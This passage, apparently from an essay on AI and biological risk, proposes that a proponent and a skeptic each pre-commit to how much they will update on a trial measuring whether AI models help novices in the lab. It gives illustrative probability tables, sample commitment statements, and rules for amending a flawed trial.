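| Success rises by half | 33% | 33% | 34% |
| Success doubles | 80% | 17% | 3% |

The trial would distinguish well between no effect and a doubling, but if AI raised success by half, the three readings would be about equally likely. Both signatories should know this before they sign, because the 2025 trial's best estimate, a factor of about 1.3 or 1.4, is in this range.

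### What each of them would sign

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the proponent sees a 70% chance that the tested models at least double novices' success, and the skeptic sees a 20% chance. For simplicity, both assume the only alternative is no effect. Both also see a 30% chance that the trial can't detect real help, for example because the participants don't learn to use the models well, in which case the results would look as if AI did nothing.

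| | Skeptic | Proponent |
|---|---|---|
| Belief before the trial | 20% | 70% |
| After a positive result | 83% | 98% |
| After an ambiguous result | 36% | 84% |
| After a null result | 7% | 43% |

These figures satisfy the expected-belief rule. They also show that an ambiguous result should make both people somewhat more confident that AI helps, because the AI group would usually be ahead in such a result, though not by enough to be significant. A skeptic who planned to ignore an ambiguous result would be giving herself an unfair advantage.

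The skeptic's statement might read:

> I think there is a 20% chance that these models at least double novices' success on these tasks. After a positive result, I will raise this estimate to about 83% and stop describing help for novices in the laboratory as unproven. I will also support strict safeguards on every model that scores as well as the tested ones, and oppose publishing the weights of such models. I may still argue, as I do today, that materials and motive keep attacks rare. After an ambiguous result, I will raise my estimate to about 36% and support a further trial. After a null result, I will lower it to about 7%, but I will not call the result proof that later models are safe.

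The proponent's might read:

> I think there is a 70% chance that these models at least double novices' success on these tasks. If the result is null, I will lower this to about 43% and stop saying that these models make novices materially more dangerous. I will also not cite their benchmark scores as evidence that they do, and I will support narrowing safeguards that block ordinary coursework. I may still worry about trained scientists, as I have already said in public. If the result is ambiguous, I will raise my estimate to about 84% and support a further trial. If the result is positive, I will raise it to about 98%, but I will not claim that the chance of an attack has doubled.

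In each statement, the author gives up something they would otherwise want to say and lists the arguments they will still make, so that nobody can later call those arguments new. The proponent could still reasonably support some precautions at 43%, but she can't describe the null result as irrelevant.

If both had trusted the trial completely, a null result would have lowered the proponent's estimate to about 7% and the skeptic's to about 1%. Most of the disagreement that remains after a null result therefore comes from doubts about the trial. The signatories could remove one of the main reasons for doubt by agreeing on a training period with the models.

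### Locking in a bad test

A binding commitment can lock people into a mistake. A contract that forbade changes would have held Active Site to its unrealistic first standard for virus production and made the trial less informative.

The signatories can allow for this within limits. They may amend the rules if both agree and no one yet knows the results by group, but the judge must later report the result under both the old and new versions. They can also list conditions under which the trial won't count. For example, the trial might count only if the internet group's success rate is between 3% and 12%, because outside that range an increase of 6.6 points would no longer be close to a doubling. The list has to be short, and the judge has to apply it. A general exception for "serious methodological problems" would let any signatory out of the commitment at will.

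Sometimes a real flaw comes to light only after the result, as when Rodriguez and colleagues found that many cloning plans in the 2025 trial could never have worked. A signatory should then publish the promised statement before making her objection. She may be right, and a later trial can test her objection. Readers will know what she had agreed to believe and can judge how much the new information should change.

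### Binding one person and not a side

One skeptic can't sign for the others. The 124 critics of integrated information theory and the Cogitate study had no obligation to the study's authors, and Brent or Batalis would not be bound by a statement that someone else signed.

This limit matters less if the signatories include people whom others follow. Organisations can also sign in their own names. A company could state what safeguards it would add after a positive result, and a research institute could state which of its published claims it would withdraw after a null one. Other prominent people could be invited to say, before the trial starts, whether they accept the terms and, if not, why. Someone who declined because the trial was too small could fairly repeat her recorded objection afterwards. Onlookers would be harder to persuade if she had said nothing until the results were published.

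People may still refuse to sign, since a vague position is more comfortable. Lucia Melloni, a leader of the consciousness project, told The New York Times that scientists "are not incentivized to kill our own ideas". Funders could change this a little by paying for trials only when advocates on both sides have signed the commitment.

### Attacks that no trial can observe

A skeptic can also object that the exercise measures the wrong thing. The dispute is over whether AI makes attacks more likely, and no trial will include an attack.

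Waiting for evidence from real attacks would be much worse. If the question were whether AI had raised the yearly chance of an attack from 1% to 3%, it would take about 147 years in a row without an attack for the evidence to favour 1% over 3% by 20 to 1.

A trial can test one link in the chain much sooner, and the commitment should cover only that link. A signatory would have to add her own conditional forecast, as the Forecasting Research Institute's respondents did, to connect laboratory success to the chance of an attack. A skeptic who thinks few capable people want to commit mass murder may honestly say that no laboratory result would change her forecast. She then shouldn't cite a null result as support for that forecast, and her commitment should instead state what evidence about motive would change her mind.
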